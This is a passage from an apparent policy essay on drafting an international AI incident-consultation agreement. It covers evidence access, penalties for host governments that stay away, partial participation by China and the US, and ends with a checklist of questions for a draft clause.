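How much the other parties could learn would depend on where the evidence was. In the Medicare case, Australia had the records of its own servers. OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies, so if the United States had stayed away in July, the other 39 parties might have had only the companies' voluntary statements. Independent testing would help only partly, because even a well-funded institute cannot test an unreleased model without access to it. That limit applies even to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose annual budget Lee and Hedlin put at almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for the main US testing agency.

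Drafters could penalize absence. For example, if the developer's host government neither attended nor supplied records within seven days, the other parties could bar the model from their government networks until it did. This would pressure a company that wanted foreign customers, but it could also provoke retaliation or discourage the host from joining the agreement. Countries that depended heavily on the model might not dare to use the rule.

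An agreement could also let a state accept only the technical consultation at first. Xi called in November for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Chinese and US governments have agreed to an incident channel. They might therefore attend consultations while rejecting the board's authority. The other parties would gain access to the governments with the most information but could not bind these states, which host the leading developers.

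### Checklist for a draft clause

- Can a government call a meeting before it knows which AI system or company caused the incident?
- Who has to look for incidents, how soon must they report them, and will someone read the message at once?
- When does each deadline start, and who records that time?
- Can the people who certify a trigger obtain evidence without the developer's consent?
- If they refuse to certify it, how else can governments get a meeting?
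- Can states outside the largest bloc reach the support threshold on their own?
- If everyone used the full time allowed in a real case, would the meeting come before the harm or the model's release?
- Which measures could the meeting adopt that day without further ratification?
- Would an interim measure last until the next meeting that could renew it, and who could end it sooner?
- If the parties cannot agree, what rule applies, and who benefits from the delay?
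- What could the other parties still learn and do if the developer's host government stayed away?
- Does the penalty for misuse apply only to deliberate deception, or could it also punish an honest mistake?
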